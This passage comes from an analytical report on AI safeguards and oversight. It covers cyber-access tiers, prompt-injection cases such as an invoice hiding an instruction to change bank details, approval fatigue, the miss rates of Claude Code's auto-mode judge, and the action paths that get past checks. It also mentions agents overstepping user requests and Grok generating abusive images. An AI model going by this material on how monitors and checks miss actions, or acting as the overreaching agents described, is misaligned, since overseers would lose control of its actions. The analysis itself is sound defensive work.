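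Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) distinguishes people with direct access to the model from those who receive only a patch or an alert, because only people with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack. This argument is stronger for patches than for lists of flaws, because a customer who could submit another company's code would learn from the list where that company was vulnerable.

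### What stays blocked

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The rule on malicious intent affects only people who reveal what they intend. Approval doesn't loosen safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

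Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage offensive operations, and Todd reports the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The safeguards on the generally available model blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 trials. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as without safeguards.

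The tiers therefore make a large difference to what the model will do, although 4 of the 50 offensive trials got past the blocks in a tier meant for defence. The result for Red Team Access is good for authorised testers, but an impostor with that access would also have met no resistance in this test. The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access wrongly blocks defensive work. Anthropic warns that approved users in any tier may still face such blocks.

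### How OpenAI's program differs

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced its two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Red is for advanced authorised testing and research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, with a paid plan and a physical security key |
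| Evidence from organisations | A published list for each tier | A business identity check, then an internal review |
| Looser safeguards on the newest general models | In every tier | Only in Red |
| Restricted models | Mythos, in every tier | GPT-5.6 Cyber in Red; GPT-6 Cyber after another approval |
| How users get it | By role or workspace | By role or API project, and usually a setting for each request |
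| Serving customers | With separate approval | Not through Daybreak; OpenAI has a separate partner program |

Anthropic's criteria make approval easier to predict than OpenAI's do. A testing firm can check Anthropic's list before applying, although meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI weighs broader factors, including an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

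The two companies also loosen their safeguards differently. Anthropic gives an approved malware analyst its best models and widens the range of permitted work with each tier. With OpenAI's Blue, the same analyst gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. The analyst has to choose between OpenAI's newest models and fewer refusals, unless their employer has Red.

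OpenAI's separate cyber models differ in their training as well as in the filters around them. The company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This training should help if an agent tries to attack a neighbouring system during a legitimate test. It gives less protection against a dishonest user, who can include someone else's system in the scope.

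In OpenAI's Codex app, Daybreak is off by default, so an approved tester keeps the standard safeguards until they switch it on. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires organisations to use single sign-on with Red. By default, their programs that call GPT-6 Cyber must connect from approved network addresses.

### Objections to verified access

Legitimate researchers lose time when they are blocked. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), a security tester complained about Anthropic's new blocks, pointing out that AI agents greatly speed up testing teams' work. The wait for approval can be short for individuals. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon under an earlier version of Anthropic's program.

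van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, tells of a block in the middle of a session and earlier ones while tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. This researcher nevertheless supports the restriction, and would have worried more if Anthropic had none.

A testing team has a more serious problem, because it may wait more than two weeks for Red Team Access. Anthropic grants Defense Access in the meantime if the team qualifies, but the CyScenarioBench results suggest that Defense Access would still block most offensive work. A firm with a test booked for next week would have to do without the model or use another one.

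Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it approves or rejects, or how often it wrongly blocks approved users. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate g in the formula above, and a few researchers' experiences are a poor substitute.

A freelance tester who applies to Anthropic as an individual can get only Defense Access, regardless of experience. Forming a company helps only if the company has its own credential, because the other way to qualify requires two certified testers. Background checks and managed devices probably cost a small firm more per employee than a large one.

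In May 2026, lawmakers raised a related concern that restrictions on sharing Glasswing's findings could disadvantage smaller companies and organisations. Glasswing served about 50 large ones at the time. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy amid this pressure.

According to Todd, Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. It also lets security companies build Mythos into their products and has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. These measures help organisations that need to defend themselves, but they don't help the freelance tester, who competes for clients with firms that have Red Team Access.

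**Stolen and shared accounts.** An attacker who takes over an approved account skips verification entirely. The limits on users reduce this risk. If each user has an independent chance q of losing control of their account in a year, the chance that an organisation with n users loses at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each user's account independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 7% for 75 users and 2.5% for 25. Phishing-resistant login lowers the chance for each account, and replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works.

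OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device, according to its troubleshooting page. This makes casual sharing harder, but an employee can still misuse their own access, and malware on an approved laptop may be able to use a session after the owner logs in. Anthropic therefore normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations have an exemption that covers only internal use.

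**Private companies decide whom to trust.** Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. At OpenAI, support staff can't override a failed verification or explain which checks led to it. OpenAI has removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

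The companies can reasonably reply that treating everyone alike would either help attackers or block defenders. OpenAI also expects to broaden access as verification and monitoring improve. There is also a reason to keep the checks secret, because an impostor could use a detailed explanation to prepare a better application. But none of this justifies leaving a wrongly rejected researcher with no independent appeal, and neither company's help pages mention one. Involving the US government in decisions on Specialized Access adds some public authority, but a European grid operator might not want a foreign government involved in the review.

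### Adjusters and policyholders

A deployer can also give different people different limits, and it usually knows its users better than the provider does. Suppose an insurer runs one assistant for both its policyholders and its claims adjusters, the employees who assess claims. The assistant's `summarize_claim` tool returns the adjuster's notes, any suspicion of fraud, and the reserve, the amount the insurer expects to pay. A policyholder who learned the reserve would have an advantage in negotiating a settlement, so only adjusters may use the tool.

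In the Cedar language that AWS's gateway uses, the rule could be:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ClaimsTools___summarize_claim",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the insurer's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "adjuster"
};
```

The last two lines check that the user's login token contains a role and that the role is "adjuster". If a policyholder types "I am an adjuster", the policy engine still denies the call, because the role comes from the login system.

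The role check alone would let every adjuster read every claim, including a neighbour's. The insurer can add a check against its own records, such as whether the claim is assigned to that adjuster. It can also give policyholders a separate `claim_status` tool that returns only the progress of their own claims. Suppose Ana is an adjuster and Ben is a policyholder:

| Request | Role check | Record check | Result |
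|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for a summary of a claim assigned to her | Pass | Pass | Allow |
| Ana asks for a summary of her neighbour's claim, assigned to a colleague | Pass | Fail | Deny |
| Ben asks for a summary of his own claim | Fail | Not needed | Deny |
| Ben asks for the status of his own claim | Pass | Pass | Allow |

The insurer also has to check its other tools. If Ben's assistant can search all company documents, including the adjusters' notes, he could get the reserve without calling `summarize_claim`.

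### Whose permissions the agent should have

The agent also needs its own access to the claims database. The easiest option is to give it a single account that can read every claim, because that works for all users. But if Ben asks for the status of his neighbour's claim and the tool doesn't check who is asking, the database checks only the agent's permissions and returns the record. The agent has then given Ben information he could not have obtained himself. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who has fewer.

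Giving the agent all of its user's permissions would solve Ben's case but create a different risk for Ana. Suppose she can read her assigned claims, approve payments up to $5,000 and change customers' bank details. She asks the agent to summarize a claim, and the file includes a repair invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the customer's bank details. An agent with all of Ana's permissions could make that change, even though she only wanted a summary.

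A safer rule is to allow an action only if three separate limits permit it:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be on every list. To apply this rule, the system has to identify both the user and the agent on each request, and the tool or database has to check both.

| What the agent tries to do | May Ana do it? | May the summary agent do it? | Does the task need it? | Result |
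|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim that Ana named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read a colleague's claim | No | Yes | No | Deny |
| Change the customer's bank details | Yes | No | No | Deny |
| Read another of Ana's claims because the invoice asks for it | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |

Only the third list stops the last action, because Ana and the agent both have permission to read that claim. The task's limit is easy to set for a summary, since the application can fix the claim number when Ana opens the file. It is much harder to set for a request such as "deal with my urgent claims", where the agent has to find out which records it needs as it works.

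An agent that runs overnight has no signed-in user, so the insurer has to give it an account with only the permissions its job requires. But if the agent stores its summaries for the adjusters in memory shared across conversations, it could later repeat the reserve to Ben without making any tool call that the gateway would deny. The insurer should apply the claim's original access limits to each stored summary and check them again before the agent reads it.

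## Human approval of single actions

A role gives a person standing permission, whereas an approval lets one proposed action go ahead. Before approving the $89 refund, for example, an employee can ask the customer for a photo of the broken kettle.

### How an approval step works

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares products by what people approve, what triggers the request, which answers they can give and how much they see, among other features. For its refunds, the shop might decide:

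| Decision | The shop's choice |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Total refunds on the order would exceed $75 |
| Information shown | The amount, the order total, earlier refunds, the customer's own words and photos |
| Possible answers | Approve, reject, or ask the customer for more |
| Who may answer | A supervisor or a manager, depending on the amount |
| How long an approval lasts | One use within 24 hours, for this order and amount only |
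| If nobody answers | Ask another supervisor after four hours; cancel after 24 and tell the customer |

If the refund went through whenever nobody answered, a busy afternoon would turn the approval step into automatic payment.

For agents with many tools, whether an action can be reversed is a good test of whether it should need approval. Jin and colleagues suggest confirmation for actions that delete, overwrite, send or publish something. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. Asking about only those calls would interrupt people far less than asking about every call.

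One approval can also cover a batch of actions or a whole plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished code. A plan gives the user context that a single command lacks, but the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

The approver also needs to know how the agent arrived at its request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent fill a file called `report.csv` with the individual invoice entries instead. When the agent requests approval to send the auditor this file, the tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, so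 the approver can spot the violation only by learning where the file's contents came from.

The system takes this history from a record of the agent's actual calls, not from the agent's own account. It also ties each approval to the exact arguments of the call. If the shop did the same, an agent that changed $89 to $98 after approval would have to ask again.

### Who may approve which refund

Suppose the shop pays refunds up to $75 automatically, lets supervisors approve up to $500, and requires a manager above that. Nobody may approve their own request. The rule for a refund that needs approval is:

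pay if approver's limit ≥ total refunded on the order AND approver ≠ requester

The total includes the new refund, so an employee can't avoid the manager by splitting $620 into two payments of $310. Suppose Priya and Tom are supervisors and Lena is a manager:

| Refund | Who tries to approve it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $89, requested by a customer | Priya | Pay |
| $620, requested by a customer | Priya | Wait for a manager |
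| $89, which Priya asked the agent to issue for a caller | Priya | Wait for Tom or Lena |
| $620 on Lena's own order | Lena | Wait for another manager |

The last two rows apply separation of duties, the principle that one person should not control every step of a sensitive transaction. This works only if the system records which person initiated the request. If the log lists the agent as the requester, Priya can ask the agent for a refund and then approve it, because the requester and approver have different names.

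With automatic refunds, an employee could also ask the agent to refund $60 on their own order without an approver seeing it. The shop should therefore have another person approve refunds on employees' own orders, whatever the amount.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

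- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

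Like the other high-risk rules, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, exempt most systems already on the market on the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm could therefore buy a tool for ranking applicants in November 2027 and keep using it without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

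The shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, so the shop can design its approval step as it likes.

### Whether approvers notice errors

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

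Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of how carefully people check commands. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

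These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative to manual approval. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

People did better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The group that decided on every action separately approved about 40% of the overreaching actions. Such frequent overreach may have kept people alert, whereas a real approver might see one bad request in hundreds.

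Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They had 80 people make 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, with 20 people using each display:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
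| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people a new display of an agent's work. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

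### Over-reliance on AI advice

Experts can also defer to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An approver who has watched an agent get hundreds of refunds right may similarly defer to it when it gets one wrong.

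The effort needed to correct a mistake also affects whether reviewers correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If Priya can approve a refund with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the shop is encouraging her to approve.

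However, people don't always defer to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. For the shop, rejecting correct advice would mean refusing customers who deserve their money.

Awareness of the risks, which Article 14 emphasises, may not make people much more careful about approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents,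 though a survey can't show what caused it. Of the developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% still often approved some actions without close review.

### How supervision changes with experience

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share exceeds 40%. Over the same period, the share of turns in which users interrupt Claude rises from 5% to about 9%.

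Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's interpretation. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or excessive (17%), so many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm.

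Having a person step in while the AI is working works for a coding task that takes an hour and leaves changes the user can undo, but not for a refund, because the money is gone before anyone can react.

Reviewers of finished code can also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that, among reviewers whose approval rate for agents' code changed noticeably, 65% approved more over time and 35% approved less. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same reviewer.

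### Fewer prompts and sandboxes

Yan's experiment shows that asking people less often isn't enough to fix approval fatigue. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the prompt came. About 60% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action separately. Fewer prompts help only if the rules settle the cases that no longer trigger a prompt, and if people read the prompts that remain.

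A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can damage. If an agent can change only a copy of the project and can't reach the internet, its user doesn't have to approve every command. But according to Anthropic, each new ability has to be configured, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

The shop could hold each refund for a day so that an employee can cancel it. It can't run refunds in a sandbox, because the customer needs real money.

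### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a model judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier, takes over most approvals. Claude can read files and edit the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the judge, unless the user has a narrow rule that allows them. The judge works in two stages:

1. A quick stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
2. If the quick stage would block the action, a slower stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

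The judge receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' results. Claude therefore can't argue for approval, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach the judge. But if Claude cancels "job abc123", the judge can't check whether that ID came from a search or Claude made it up.

After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

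Its published miss rates vary widely:

| Test | Size | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases at Anthropic in which Claude overstepped | 52 actions | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 actions | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not published | 7% |
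| Deliberately ambiguous requests, in an outside test | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The first test is the most realistic, but it has only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

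The outside test targeted that weakness. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that many of the risky actions were file edits, which never reached the judge. The 81% figure therefore applies to auto mode as a whole on hard cases, not to the judge's accuracy in ordinary work.

The judge wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17% of the 52 real cases. Its quick stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the real cases. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

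In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers blocked 143. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding an inattentive person to auto mode would have prevented almost no additional dangerous commands.

Other evidence from Anthropic is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work. In a separate test, none of 720 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The models also resisted nearly all such attacks without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about the judge.

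Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283. This is reasonable because, without auto mode, users usually didn't review actions carefully. By June, nearly half of command-line users had written rules to let shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

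### How much review a shop can afford

The time a company spends on approvals is

hours per day = actions per day × share sent to a person × minutes per review / 60

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day and sends 15% of them to a person:

| Refund | Number per day | Minutes per review | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 | 1,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Over $75, up to $500 | 285 | 2 | 9.5 |
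| Over $500 | 15 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 11 |

If only one supervisor is available for six hours a day, that person has 76 seconds to decide on each refund. If each decision takes two minutes, 105 refund requests would go unanswered every day.

The shop could reduce the load by raising its automatic limit to $100. If 120 of the 285 refunds fall between $75 and $100, this would save four hours a day. Whether it should depends on how well supervisors review. Let w be the share of these refunds that the shop shouldn't pay, d the share of bad refunds that a supervisor catches, a the amount and c the cost of one review. If supervisors never reject a good refund, review pays for itself when

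w × d × a > c

If reviewing an $89 refund costs $1 in wages, a supervisor who catches 80% of bad refunds is worth the cost when more than 1.4% of refunds are bad. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, more than 8.3% would have to be bad, so inattentive review can cost more than it saves.

### When approval is a real check

Approval is a real check when the approver has independent information, enough time, and the authority to refuse without penalty. The manager who has six minutes for each of 15 large refunds a day probably meets these conditions, but the supervisor who has 76 seconds for each of 285 refunds probably doesn't, especially if the shop judges supervisors by how fast they clear the queue.

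In the supervisor's case, approval mainly shifts blame to the person who approved. The log records that a named employee approved the refund, even though the shop had made careful review impossible. The same happens when a developer approves a destructive command after 50 harmless ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the term "illusion of accountability" for the result of showing people long records that they can't effectively check.

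Even weak approval offers some protection against repeated fraud. If a supervisor catches each fraudulent refund with an independent probability of 13.6%, a colleague who submits ten has a 77% chance of being caught at least once. But at the same catch rate, a single irreversible mistake, such as deleting the customer database, would still get through 86% of the time.

A company can measure whether its approvers review proposals carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they can take effect. Asking the approvers is less reliable, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people may not notice their own oversight weakening.

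The shop could test the approval step by adding six wrong refunds a day to the supervisor's queue, or 30 in a working week. The step works if the supervisor catches 27 of them. If the supervisor catches only 4, the shop is in effect paying refunds of up to $500 automatically, and it should either hire more reviewers or set its fixed limits as if nobody were reviewing refunds.

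## Uses and actions the checks do not see

The shop's $75 rule covers only refunds that go through the gateway, and an agent that can run code might contact the payment system directly. Other limits fail even when the request reaches a check, because nothing in the request shows what the user will do with the answer. Some products have no working check.

### Where a check sits and what it covers

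*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 kinds of path by which a model's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool. It then identifies which paths a check would cover from each of eight placements, including no check at all. "Agent software" in the table means the program that runs the model and passes on its tool calls.

| Where the check sits | Paths covered, of 15 | Paths covered in some set-ups | What the check can read |
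|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 3 | The full request |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1, and the block closes 1 more | 4 | The full request |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3, and the block closes 1 more | 4 | The full request |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | 1 | Tool name, arguments, session |
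| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 1 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent software | 5 | 1 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 1 | File paths, network addresses, which program started which |

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and other programs have to go through it to open a file or connect to a network. Five of the 15 paths get past a check placed anywhere outside the kernel, so combining such checks doesn't catch them either. Adding a gateway to the permission system, for example, leaves the number of missed paths at five.

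A kernel check covers the most paths but provides the least information about what an action means. For the $89 refund, a gateway can read the tool's name, the order number and the amount. A kernel check would record only that the agent's program had connected to the payment server, so it couldn't distinguish a refund of $89 from one of $8.90. It would also record the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine. The shop can't enforce its $75 limit with a kernel check, but it could enforce a rule that the agent may connect only to the gateway.

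Most of the table comes from analysis, not measurement. The experiments used 15 fixed actions that covered only four of the 15 paths. Software replayed these actions without a language model, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. On those four paths, the coverage of the gateways and the checks inside the agent software matched the researchers' predictions. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check.

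ActPlane, the kernel check in this test, covered 7 of the 15 actions, well below what a check in the kernel could cover. It missed every tool call because it had no monitoring attached to the operations that carried them. The other set-up missed 8 actions, including all 7 that ActPlane covered, so a deployer using both would have covered 14 of the 15, judging by the two runs. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of combination.

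These counts measure coverage, not the quality of decisions. A rule that allowed every refund would count as covering the refund tool. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models and have no proof that it is complete.

Deployers can often close a path more easily than they can check it. In the experiments, blocking all network traffic outside the gateway stopped both attempts to connect directly. The shop could do the same, give its refund agent no way to run code, and keep the payment system's password inside the refund tool. An agent that found another route to the payment system would then have no password to log in with.

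A coding agent needs to run programs, so its deployer can't close as many paths and has a stronger reason to add a sandbox or a kernel check. Any deployer can also test the check before each run, as the researchers did in their experiments, by attempting an action that the rules must deny and continuing only if the check blocks and records it.

### One request, two purposes

A check that reads an entire request may still lack the fact that determines whether the use is permissible. In each row below, the user could send the same words for either purpose.

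| Request | Permitted purpose | Forbidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise these ten CVs | Filing them in a database | Rejecting applicants without anyone reading the CVs |
| Find this person's current address | Delivering court papers | Stalking |
| List late deliveries by driver | Planning better routes | Dismissing a driver without a review |
| Summarise this insurance claim | Preparing a claims handler for a call | Refusing the claim with no handler involved |

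This is a different problem from classifier errors, which better training can reduce. Suppose a firm's recruiters send 1,000 identical requests to summarise CVs, and 50 of them are for the forbidden purpose. A check that reads only the text has to treat all 1,000 alike. If it allows them, it misses 50 violations, and if it blocks them, it refuses 950 legitimate requests. Where m is the share of identical requests with a forbidden purpose,

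lowest possible error rate = min(m, 1 − m)

Here that is 5%, however good the classifier is.

A missed violation can be much worse than a wrongful refusal. If h is the harm from one forbidden use and c is the cost of refusing one legitimate user, blocking is better when

m × h > (1 − m) × c

If 5% of requests are misuse (m = 5%), blocking them all is justified only when the harm from allowing one misuse is more than 19 times the loss from blocking one legitimate request. That is plausible for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less so for requests to summarize a CV. This helps explain why Anthropic blocks some legitimate virology requests.

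Real requests often contain clues to the user's purpose. The scammers whose accounts OpenAI banned revealed theirs by recording a "kill" value for each victim. The checks are least effective against users who know the rule and leave their purpose out of the conversation.

A user can also take an answer out of the product and misuse it elsewhere. A recruiter could ask a chatbot for each applicant's years of experience, paste the answers into a spreadsheet and sort the column. The sorting ranks the applicants, but it involves no AI and the chatbot's provider can't observe it. A running total across requests can catch some jobs that a user splits up, but only while all the pieces stay within the same product.

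Government contracts have the same weakness. Under Anthropic's rules for the US Defense Department, a request to summarise 500 intercepted messages could be permitted foreign intelligence work or forbidden mass surveillance of Americans, and a check could not distinguish the two unless the messages revealed whose they were.

A deployer can sometimes check the resulting action instead of the purpose of a request. A firm can't know why a recruiter wants CV summaries, but its recruitment system handles every rejection and could block each one until a named person has opened the CV and recorded a reason. That person may still not read the CV carefully, but the check covers rejections based on summaries from any chatbot or on rankings made in a spreadsheet.

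Asking users to choose their purpose from a list is a weaker measure, because a dishonest recruiter will choose a permitted one. Still, an investigator can compare the declared purpose with what the recruiter did later, and the declaration makes it harder for the recruiter to claim not to have known the rule.

Neither measure helps if the harm happens outside the systems the deployer controls. A stalker who has obtained an address needs nothing more from the product. For such requests, the provider has to decide whether to withhold the information from everyone, restrict it to verified users, or accept some misuse and leave it to the police.

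### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The company then receives no prompts or answers from those computers and has no user accounts to suspend.

| Limit | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's classifiers | The provider can run them on every request | Run only if the user installs them |
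| Log review and account bans | Possible, if the provider keeps the data | Not possible |
| Refusals learned in training | Present | Present until someone trains them away |
| Deployer's rules on tool calls | Work | Work |
| Written limits on use | Usage policy | The licence, if it contains any |

Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits a list of uses, whereas Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, allows use for any purpose. To enforce a restriction, the provider has to discover the violation, identify the person responsible and usually go to court. Ending the licence doesn't remove the model file from that person's computer.

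The provider also can't repair a model that people have already downloaded. When researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a classifier on its own servers. The provider of a downloadable model can publish a safer version, but users who want the old behaviour can keep the old file.

The shop loses much less by choosing a downloadable model, because its refund limit never depended on the provider. The agent in the NOMOS tests, for example, ran on a downloadable model. These models can also suit a deployer with strict limits of its own, such as a hospital that can't accept Anthropic's data retention. The hospital could run one on its own servers and add its own checks.

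The difference between hosted and downloaded models matters most for people who want to do something forbidden, since they can run a downloaded model without the checks. If a hosted model refuses to write a fraudulent letter, a downloaded one may write it, and the company behind the hosted model won't find out. A provider's safeguards therefore reduce misuse of its own product more than they reduce misuse overall, except where no downloadable model is capable enough for the task.

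The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent may make this arrangement harder to maintain, because whether the ban covers a system depends partly on how reliable its safeguards are. A regulator might not accept the filter on a downloadable image generator as reliable if users can switch it off by deleting a line of code. The provider would have a better defence if the model itself could not produce the images, for example because of how the provider chose its training data. The ban is about AI systems, so it is less clear how it applies to a model published without an application.

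### Grok's sexualised images of real people

Several AI models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 while testers were measuring their hacking ability. Those tests ran without the released products' safeguards, so they don't measure how well those safeguards work. Failures in products already in use are better evidence of that.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photos by typing a short request. Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

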